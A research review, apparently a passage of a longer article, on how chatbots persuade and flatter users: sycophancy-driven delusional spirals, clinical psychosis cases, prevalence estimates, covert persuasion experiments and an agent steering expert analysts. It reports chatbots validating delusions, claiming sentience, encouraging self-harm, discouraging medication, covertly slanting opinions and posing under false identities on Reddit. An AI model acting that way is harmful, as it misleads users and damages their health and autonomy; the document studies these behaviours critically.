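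Participants' uncertainty may have helped the misleading chatbot. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed questions on subjects such as physics and probability with an assistant that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. True answers were more persuasive than false ones only when people were already very confident in their own answer. Someone who knows a subject has a better chance of noticing a bad argument. Costello and colleagues deliberately chose people who were unsure, for whom truth may have the least advantage. Their results don't show how easily a chatbot could persuade a firm sceptic or make a committed believer even more certain.

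In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely much more on an assistant that had always been right (67% of the time) than on one that had always been wrong (21%). Without this feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time, at least as often as the one that was always right (38%). People who discuss conspiracy theories with a chatbot rarely get such feedback.

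All the misleading chatbots in these studies were following instructions, so the results measure what a model can do when instructed, not how often chatbots promote conspiracy theories in ordinary use. A chatbot can also strengthen a user's false belief without such instructions, by agreeing with it.

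## Chatbots that reinforce a user's false belief, including in people with no psychiatric history

Sycophancy comes mainly from post-training, which rewards a chatbot for answers that people like, including answers that agree with them. Its effect can build up over a long conversation, because a model bases each reply on what came before. Suppose a user remarks that a pattern in some numbers may be important. The chatbot calls it a promising discovery and gives it a name. The user then asks what the discovery could be used for, and the chatbot answers as if the discovery were real. After fifty such exchanges, the user has read a lot of apparent confirmation, all of it based on their own first remark. Some chatbots also store notes about a user for later conversations, so opening a new chat may not get rid of the idea.

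A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot confirm and enlarge a false belief. In psychiatry, a delusion is a belief that someone holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. Delusions are a symptom of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can also involve hallucinations and disordered thinking. They can also occur in mania, a state of extreme energy and elation in which people sleep very little. News reports often use the term "AI psychosis", but in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom rather than a diagnosis.

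### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days because it made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several "reward signals", which score replies on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It also found that stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that they generally did.

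Before the release, the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company trusted the users' reaction over the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call". People enjoy being agreed with, so a trial that measured whether they liked the model was unlikely to reveal the problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

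The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The withdrawn version was therefore in general use for only a few days and can't explain most of the reported delusions. But OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, so the restored version was also sycophantic to some degree.

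Anthropic found a similar conflict between approval and accuracy in its own chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found that users gave these a thumbs-up more often than average. A reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes gave higher scores to the distorting ones. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that users may want to defer to a chatbot on some matters, but a developer that trains on such ratings will still get more of this behaviour.

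### How even a perfect reasoner could spiral

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a flattering chatbot can lead even a perfectly rational user into false beliefs. The simulated user always correctly applies Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief.

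The user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous and starts out at 50% for each. In the model, vaccines are safe, but the evidence is mixed: each fact has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way. Every round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to her confidence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
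2. The chatbot looks up two facts.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random and tells the truth. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and makes it up if necessary.
4. The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each claim that vaccines are dangerous multiplies the odds she gives to that view by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, and each claim that they are safe divides the odds by 1.5. Her confidence therefore depends only on how many more claims she has heard on one side than on the other.

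| Extra claims for the false view | Odds that it is true | User's confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99% |

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of chatbot sycophancy. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false view within 100 rounds. Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but they happened in half of the conversations with one that was always sycophantic. In the other half, the user became just as sure of the truth. The outcome depended on which opinion the user happened to voice early on, because the sycophantic chatbot had no preferred answer. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% of its replies caused more spirals than an impartial one. An earlier study that the researchers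 cite put the rate of sycophancy in leading models at 50% to 70%.

The model also gives a way to test two obvious remedies. One is to stop the chatbot from making things up. This reduced the number of spirals but did not prevent them, because a truthful chatbot can still choose which facts to mention. When the user voices the false view, at least one of the two facts supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), and an always-sycophantic chatbot will report that one. When she voices the true view, it has to report a misleading fact only 16% of the time (0.4²), when both facts are misleading. If her confidence in the false view is *p*, the chance that the next fact supports it is

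0.64*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*).

This is more than one half once *p* passes about 71%, and from then on true facts will on average push her further into error. The table shows that three misleading facts in a row at the start are enough to bring her past that point. Selected facts had a similar effect on real people in the conspiracy experiments, where GPT-4o could still raise belief in a theory after researchers told it to be accurate.

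The other remedy is to warn the user. In this version, she knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and uses its replies to estimate how sycophantic it is. Spirals became much rarer, but when 10% to 50% of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic, they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, she noticed the flattery and stopped trusting the chatbot. When Chandra and colleagues combined the remedies, the truthful chatbot misled the warned user more often than the lying one did, probably because a biased selection of facts is harder to detect than invented ones.

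The simulated user, however, has no other source of information, such as a friend or a newspaper, and never takes time to reconsider. She also starts out giving the false view a 50% chance of being true, which may be realistic for a worried parent reading about vaccines but not for someone who comes to believe that the universe is fake. If she started at one in a million, she would need 46 extra claims in its favour to reach 99%. She would also hardly ever voice the false view, so a sycophantic chatbot would mostly confirm the truth. The model therefore explains how a suspicion can become certainty, but not why a person starts to take a very strange idea seriously.

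### Agreement in everyday quarrels

Agreement also affects the judgement of real people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often on average. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, although forum members had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong. The models endorsed 47% of the harmful acts users described, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

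The study's headline figure is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This seems to be an average of differences in percentage points, since the human rate for the forum posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. The rates for general advice and harmful acts leave out replies that took no clear side. The typical model took a side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice, so users would get explicit endorsement less often than these figures suggest.

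The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which most people would blame them, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people rated themselves, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the AI took their side than when it disagreed.

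| Experiment | Feeling of being in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, labelled as AI or human (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about them, but they were still large for a single conversation. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of people whose chatbot had agreed with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those whose chatbot had not.

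Participants rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to come back for similar advice. Some called the chatbot "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but the reply influenced them just as much. A warm tone did not change their judgement either, so making a chatbot sound less friendly is unlikely to solve the problem.

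Every participant received either agreement or disagreement, so the experiments can't separate the harm of flattery from the benefit of criticism. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply, but found that people often took neutrality as approval. Feeling too sure of oneself after a quarrel is also very different from having a delusion. Still, the results show that people with no particular vulnerability respond to a chatbot's agreement, even if only by a point or so on a scale.

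### Individual cases and medical histories

Eugene Torres, an accountant, began using ChatGPT for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe and could escape only by unplugging his mind from it. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine, a drug that can itself distort perception, and to cut ties with his family. He survived. Chandra and colleagues, who summarise the case from reporting in the *New York Times*, write that he had no history of mental illness, but they cite no medical records.

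They also mention Allan Brooks, who became convinced during long conversations with a chatbot that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, but they make no claim about his psychiatric history. Both men eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering them but kept spiralling, much like the warned user in the simulation.

Clinical reports describe patients' histories in more detail. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on both a transcript and a full medical assessment. The patient, a man in his thirties in Britain, took a large dose of psilocybin mushrooms at a recreational event, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He slept about five hours in total over the next six nights. He talked at length to GPT-4o about what he saw as a spiritual awakening, and came to believe that his brain had been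 rewired and perfected.

The chatbot gave him some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan, but mostly it encouraged him. It told him "You're not crazy… you might be a prototype for what's next", and suggested ways to promote his revelations to the public. When he asked what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight into their condition, and praised him for checking. Nothing in the transcript suggests he had asked it to be so supportive, although he may have in another chat.

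His partner and a friend took him to hospital, where doctors prescribed olanzapine, a drug for psychosis and mania. The chatbot discouraged him from taking it, and he cited its advice when he refused. Doctors then detained him under mental health law. His care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". Over two weeks of treatment, his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas faded. He later recovered fully and described the episode as a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis".

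For this patient, "no prior psychiatric history" is based on a clinical assessment, which is stronger evidence than a newspaper's summary. He had no earlier diagnosis, took no regular medication and knew of no mental illness in his family. But he used ketamine and psilocybin a few times a year, had gambling debts and was still affected by the death of a parent. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause and that any contribution from the chatbot is speculative.

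*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital after a week of total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She heard voices and had grandiose delusions. Her parents had found thousands of messages to a chatbot on her phone, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, it suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her manic symptoms disappeared over three weeks of treatment, but she later became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. She had a history of anxiety and depressive symptoms and a family history of mood disorders. She had also been drinking strong energy drinks and probably had a viral infection.

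Terms such as "new-onset psychosis" can therefore mislead. Shah and Morrin mention an earlier case of a medical professional who believed she was communicating with a dead relative through ChatGPT. The clinicians who published the case called it new-onset. She had never been psychotic before, but she had depression, anxiety and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

Some claims about users' psychiatric histories come from lawsuits. Moore and colleagues note that two American legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025, which included allegations of dependency, delusions and suicide. A complaint's claim that someone was healthy before using a chatbot is one side's allegation, which the company can dispute. Chandra and colleagues cite press reports that connect delusional spirals with at least 14 deaths, but a reported connection does not establish that a chatbot caused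 a death.

### What the chat logs contain

Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, a total of 391,562 messages. Many of these people came from the Human Line Project, a support group, and some had already told their stories to journalists. The researchers listed 28 features, such as suicidal thoughts or a chatbot's claim to be sentient, and had a Gemini model check every message for them. On a sample of 560 messages, agreement between the model and the researchers was only moderate, about the same as agreement among the researchers themselves.

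More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Conversations went on much longer after either side expressed affection or romantic interest, and such messages often appeared close to claims that the chatbot was sentient. Intimacy may keep people talking, or people who talk for longer may be more likely to become intimate.

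The chatbots usually responded to suicidal thoughts by acknowledging the person's feelings, but in a few cases they encouraged self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them about a third of the time. These messages were rare, but they are the most serious failures in the logs because any reasonable safeguard should catch them. Moore and colleagues suggest that safeguards may weaken as conversations grow longer. OpenAI has since worked on recognising danger that becomes clear only over many messages, but this work initially covered only self-harm and harm to others, which leaves out most delusions.

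The logs can't show how common these patterns are, because the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Chatbots may flatter those users in most messages too. The researchers also didn't ask for medical records in the survey, so the study can't show how many of the 19 had been ill before.

### How common it is

Estimates now exist from two AI companies and one large hospital system, but they count different things.

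In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, as do 0.01% of messages. Shah and Morrin convert the first figure to 560,000 people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and the two groups partly overlap.

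OpenAI warns that its system can't catch rare cases without some false alarms. Suppose, hypothetically, that 200 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 160 of them and wrongly flags 540 other users will count 700 people, or 0.07%, when the true figure is 0.02%. A detector that misses many cases could instead produce a figure that is too low. Even a perfect count would include people who were already ill and happened to use ChatGPT that week, so the figure is not an estimate of how many people the chatbot has harmed.

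Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. An automated system rated each one for "reality distortion potential", the risk that it would lead the user to false beliefs. It rated the risk severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude endorsed stories of persecution or a user's claim to a grand spiritual identity, with words such as "CONFIRMED". Some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed and acted on them. The researchers could examine only one conversation at a time, so they would have missed false beliefs that grew over many chats.

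The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and health than in technical ones. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Claude, its users, or the kinds of chats they choose to rate may have changed.

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes described chatbot use worsening their psychosis.

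| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Messages with such signs | 0.01% |
| Sharma and colleagues, January 2026 | Claude conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Bergson and colleagues, October 2026 | Mental health patients whose notes link chatbot use to worse psychosis | 0.013% |

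Bergson and colleagues write that their result "converges" with OpenAI's, but the similarity means little because their figure is a share of hospital patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users in a week or of messages. The hospital figure is probably too low even for its own population, because a case was counted only if the patient mentioned a chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. It also leaves out people who never sought treatment.

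Other clinicians have seen similar cases. A Danish study of psychiatric records, which Moore and colleagues cite, found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have been harmful. The harms included delusions, encouragement of self-harm and worsened eating disorders, according to Petrova (2026) in *AI and mental health*. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* summarises a *New York Times* survey of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. One of them, a Vanderbilt psychologist, had seen seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. These reports show that clinicians in many places are seeing the problem, but we can't use them to estimate how common it is, since clinicians who have seen a striking case are probably more likely to respond to a survey about it.

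### Did the chatbot cause the delusion?

The Vanderbilt records suggest that chatbots worsen delusions much more often than they start them. Two researchers sorted the 28 patients by the chatbot's apparent role. It had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases, was the subject of the delusion in six, and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. The researchers judged each case from clinical notes using an unvalidated scheme, and three cases are too few to support any general conclusion.

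For 17 of the 28, this was their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among patients who had used chatbots harmlessly (3 of 17) or who had delusions about AI without any recorded chatbot use (8 of 28). Most patients in the first group still had a psychiatric history, as 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital. A person can be treated for depression for years before a first psychotic episode.

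A person with no psychiatric history can still be vulnerable to psychosis, since everyone who develops a psychotic illness has a first episode, and many have no diagnosis until then. In University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis*, a psychiatrist explains that psychosis often begins when a shock such as a strong drug, a breakup or a bereavement affects someone already at risk, and that a chatbot could be a new kind of trigger. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, likewise propose that a person's vulnerabilities combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and false claims. On this view, both contribute to the illness, and a predisposed person might have stayed well, or become less ill, without the chatbot.

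Becoming ill may also lead people to use chatbots. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, says in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. They may turn to a chatbot for those answers. Mania makes people sleepless and talkative, so thousands of late-night messages could be an early symptom.

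Timing alone can't establish a chatbot's role in psychosis, because chatbots are now so common that many people who become psychotic will have used one shortly before by coincidence. In a British survey cited by Shah and Morrin, over a third of adults said they had used one to support their mental health. The transcript from Shah and Morrin's patient begins after he took the drugs, which suggests that the drugs were the trigger. The girl's messages began three months before she reached hospital, which is consistent with a larger role for the chatbot, but she had several other risk factors.

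Sleep loss can contribute to mania, and a chatbot may do harm partly by keeping someone awake. The girl said she "would stay up at night for 5 hours speaking to it", so her lost sleep may not be a separate explanation from the chatbot. The same applies to drugs in Torres's case, since he increased his dose on the chatbot's advice.

Recovery after someone stops using a chatbot is weak evidence of the chatbot's role, because other things usually change at the same time. Within days, the British patient stopped using ChatGPT, stopped taking drugs, began sleeping and received medication. Any of these could have helped. He later stopped taking olanzapine and still recovered, but by then he had been away from both chatbots and psychedelics for weeks.

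Transcripts are the best evidence that the chatbot made a difference. They show which ideas came from the user, which the chatbot added, and what it advised about treatment. The British patient might have developed the same grandiose beliefs without ChatGPT, but he gave a chatbot's advice as a reason for refusing his medication, which is a direct harm whatever caused the psychosis. Selective reporting remains a problem, since people seldom publish chats in which a chatbot talked someone out of a delusion or persuaded them to see a doctor. When the British patient later gave the same prompt to a different model, it told him to consult a health professional.

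If sycophancy contributes to delusions, less sycophantic models should cause fewer of them. Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 date from after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, but that period covers more than half of the study, and clinicians may have become more alert to the problem over time. OpenAI reports that clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did especially badly in long conversations, while GPT-5.2 Instant challenged delusional ideas more often. But newer models have not solved the problem. Psychiatric News reports that in March 2026, researchers found that every version of ChatGPT they tested gave inappropriate replies to psychotic prompts at a rate they considered unacceptable.

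All of these tests grade the chatbot's replies, not what happens to people afterwards. Researchers can't ethically expose vulnerable people to a flattering chatbot for months to see who becomes ill. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a more practical approach, a study with Stanford that will compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. Researchers could then check whether symptoms began before the long conversations, and whether patients described as having no psychiatric history really had none.

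## Influence in ordinary use and outside experiments

Almost all the persuasion experiments described so far paid people to discuss a chosen subject with a chatbot. In ordinary use, people ask for recipes, computer code or help with a letter, and the company behind the chatbot can't make them talk about politics. In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues tested how much a slanted chatbot changes people's opinions under these conditions.

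### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The 4,423 people who enrolled could bring over their preferences from the chatbot they normally used. They spent four weeks getting used to the new one, with small payments for tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

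- The stealth group (1,422 people) used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of a universal basic income.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the same assistant without those instructions.
- The overt group (632 people) also used the ordinary assistant, but at the end they had one openly persuasive conversation about a basic income with a separate chatbot.

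Everyone received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject they liked.

The hidden instructions told the model to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, and to add a sentence or two about a basic income "as a natural continuation, not a lecture". The model could do this at most once per conversation, and had to leave the subject alone if no opening came up. A second model checked these additions, and if one at the end of a reply seemed forced, the software deleted it before the user saw it.

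After eight weeks, the stealth group's attitudes had moved 0.034 SD towards the chatbot's side, or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The single overt conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. In terms of votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the stealth instructions changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by 21.

The true effect of the stealth instructions may be zero. The margin of error runs from almost zero to 0.069 SD, and seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect. Yet Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income as the subject because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. Few Americans have firm views on it, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas.

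### Why so little got through

The chatbot rarely had a chance to persuade users. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added a story about the economy to each user's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. These changes raised the share to 60% by the end. The researchers estimate that reaching 60% without them would have taken another 11 weeks.

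Even then, 40% of the stealth group never encountered the subject of basic income, and the chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. The topics people raised on the service show that the chatbot would have had even fewer chances to bring up most other political subjects.

| Subject of the conversation | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Everyday money and work | 4.5% |
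| Economic problems | 1.8% |
| The war in Iran | 0.7% |
| Immigration | 0.3% |
| Abortion | 0.04% |

If the instructions had no effect on the 40% of people who never came across the subject of a basic income, the whole average effect came from the other 60%. Their attitudes would then have moved by 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.06 SD. This estimate would be wrong if, for example, the instructions also affected attitudes by changing the tone of replies that never mentioned a basic income.

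Velez and colleagues' own estimate is slightly higher, at 0.068 SD. The chatbot sometimes mentioned a basic income without arguing for its assigned side, so they counted only people who had at least one conversation in which it did argue for that side. The instructions raised the share of these people by 51 percentage points, so they divided by 0.51 instead of 0.60.

On either figure, people who heard the argument moved less than a fifth as far as people in the overt group, so a lack of openings explains only part of the failure. The argument itself must also have been weak. A typical stealth conversation included about 54 words on a basic income, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Hearing the argument more often didn't seem to help. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The third of people with the most predicted openings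 had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their attitudes moved no further.

Both of the service's models were persuasive in a test on 1,000 members of the survey panel Prolific. One overt conversation about a basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2, the default model, and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, the optional advanced one. Both effects were well above the 0.36 SD among the voters in the field experiment. Regular survey takers may be easier to persuade than people who signed up to use a chatbot, although the two groups also differed in other ways.

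The ten-to-one comparison probably exaggerates the difference between stealth and overt persuasion, because people rated their views immediately after the overt conversation but often weeks after a stealth one. In the British study of 707 issues, about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If the overt effect here faded at the same rate, it would fall to about 0.14 SD, still four times the stealth effect. Velez and colleagues planned to check this with another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

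Timing may have weakened the stealth effect too. Among people whose conversations offered an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, the stealth instructions moved attitudes by 0.10 SD, three times the overall figure. This fits the possibility that each brief mention had some effect that then wore off, but it is only suggestive because these people were not randomly selected.

A determined company could also go further than these researchers did, by training a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to, or by continuing for years. On the other hand, the researchers paid people to keep using the service and steered them towards economic subjects, which would have made persuasion easier than in normal use. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more wary. The experiment is good evidence that a few subtle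 sentences have little effect over two months, at least on one subject.

### Being noticed

Grok, a widely used chatbot, brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, pushing a political claim on people who hadn't asked about it. A chatbot can reach more people by raising a subject whether or not it fits, but this is hard to hide. Grok's remarks were so out of place that they soon became news, and by 17 May 2025 the *New York Times* had published a column about them.

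Some people in the field experiment noticed the persuasion even when the instructions were cautious. The stealth group was slightly more likely than the control group to say that the service was biased (by 0.12 SD) and was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it less, but they were earning money by using it. The persuasion was far more obvious in the overt chat, which people rated 1.55 SD higher than an ordinary chat for trying to persuade them.

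Velez and colleagues argue that a company therefore faces a trade-off, because whatever makes covert persuasion stronger also makes it easier to detect and more likely to drive users away. They also used the overt instructions to generate new replies to the opening messages of 437 stealth conversations. A reward model scored the stealth replies higher than the overt ones. When the overt replies did not mention a basic income, neither kind scored clearly higher.

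The trade-off applies mainly to subjects the user hasn't raised. When someone asks about a subject directly, an answer that favours one side doesn't look out of place.

### When the task touches the subject

Velez and colleagues had tried this on the same service in July 2026, before the main experiment. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. Hidden instructions told it to argue to a random half of them that social media is good for mental health, not to mention harms, and to steer web searches towards favourable evidence. It gave the others a balanced account.

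The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, five times the effect of the stealth instructions on views of a basic income. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10 SD, and after nine weeks it had almost disappeared. People who had used the slanted version were also less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and this effect lasted about eight weeks, longer than most. This was a pilot without a published plan, and the researchers compared a slanted answer with a balanced one rather than with no answer. Still, nobody had told these participants about the slant, so secrecy alone doesn't make persuasion weak.

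An Anthropic study shows a much stronger influence on people at work. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference (using data to work out what causes what) to analyse a programme of advice for farmers. The specialists worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and had to recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should extend the programme to all its farms or end it. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions.

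The task involved five decisions that a competent analyst could reasonably make either way. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the options.

| Decision | One option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per dollar of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between them | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Only those enrolled in the programme |
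| How to weight them | Each farm equally | By how much they produce |
| What to recommend | Extend the programme | End it |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the participants didn't know this. The agent's hidden instructions required it to argue honestly, never falsify data, and switch options if the data clearly supported the other one, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study.

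On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's support for an option, rather than for the alternative, raised the share of analysts choosing it from about 14% to about 86%, an effect of 72 percentage points. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed, so they can't all have followed it just because they had no view of their own.

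The effect of the agent's preference on the final recommendation was only 17 points, which could be chance, but the earlier choices largely settled that recommendation. In an invented example, the programme raises yield per hectare by 5% and farmers' costs by 3%, so yield per dollar rises by only about 2%. The cooperative's board wanted an improvement of roughly 3% to 4%, so it would extend the programme if it judged by yield per hectare and end it if it judged by yield per dollar. In the study, the agent's preferences on the analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent could therefore steer a conclusion by influencing the earlier choices, without arguing for the conclusion itself.

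Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the analysts could later recall most of what they had decided, and that over half felt they had contributed more to the recommendation than the agent had. But when the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent, so an employer who read their reports would have little idea where the reasoning came from.

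This was a small study with an imaginary client, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had begun. Since both options were always defensible, no analyst made a mistake by following the agent, and some may have seen no reason to argue. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along. The results probably differ from those of the field experiment mainly because each analyst had to settle these questions that day and the agent gave its opinion at the moment of choice.

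IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, states that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The analyses without AI also took longer, a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. According to the same report, the researchers suggest having the agent give the strongest case for both options, or ask for the analyst's view before giving its own. Turner recommends standing instructions that make the agent point out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently.

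In the experiment, coin flips made different agents favour different options, but a real model is likely to have the same preferences wherever people use it. If twenty teams analyse a question with the same model and reach the same answer, their agreement may reflect the model's preferences more than the evidence, even though the reports would appear to come from twenty independent experts.

### People who had not agreed to take part

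Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. GPT-4o replied to posts through accounts posing as ordinary members. Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, reports that these accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds. In an earlier OpenAI test, paid raters judged arguments written for the same kind of post, and GPT-4o reached only about the 78th percentile.

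The accounts also used false identities. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

The main ethical objection is that the forum's members had invited arguments from people but had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Someone moved by a survivor's account of rape could not know that the survivor did not exist, so they could not judge the evidence. This is deception under the definitions used earlier, however good the rest of the argument was. Researchers can study similar questions without such deception. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, and Costello and colleagues corrected the conspiracy theories that their chatbot had promoted.

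Linch also calls the experiment unethical but considers it more realistic for that reason, since people who misuse AI will lie too. This is a fair point, because honest experiments leave out such lies. But the ranking doesn't measure how far anyone's opinion moved, and it can't separate the model's skill from the effect of the invented life stories. The forum was also an unusually favourable place for persuasion, because everyone who posts there is asking to be argued with, so the researchers didn't have to win anyone's attention.

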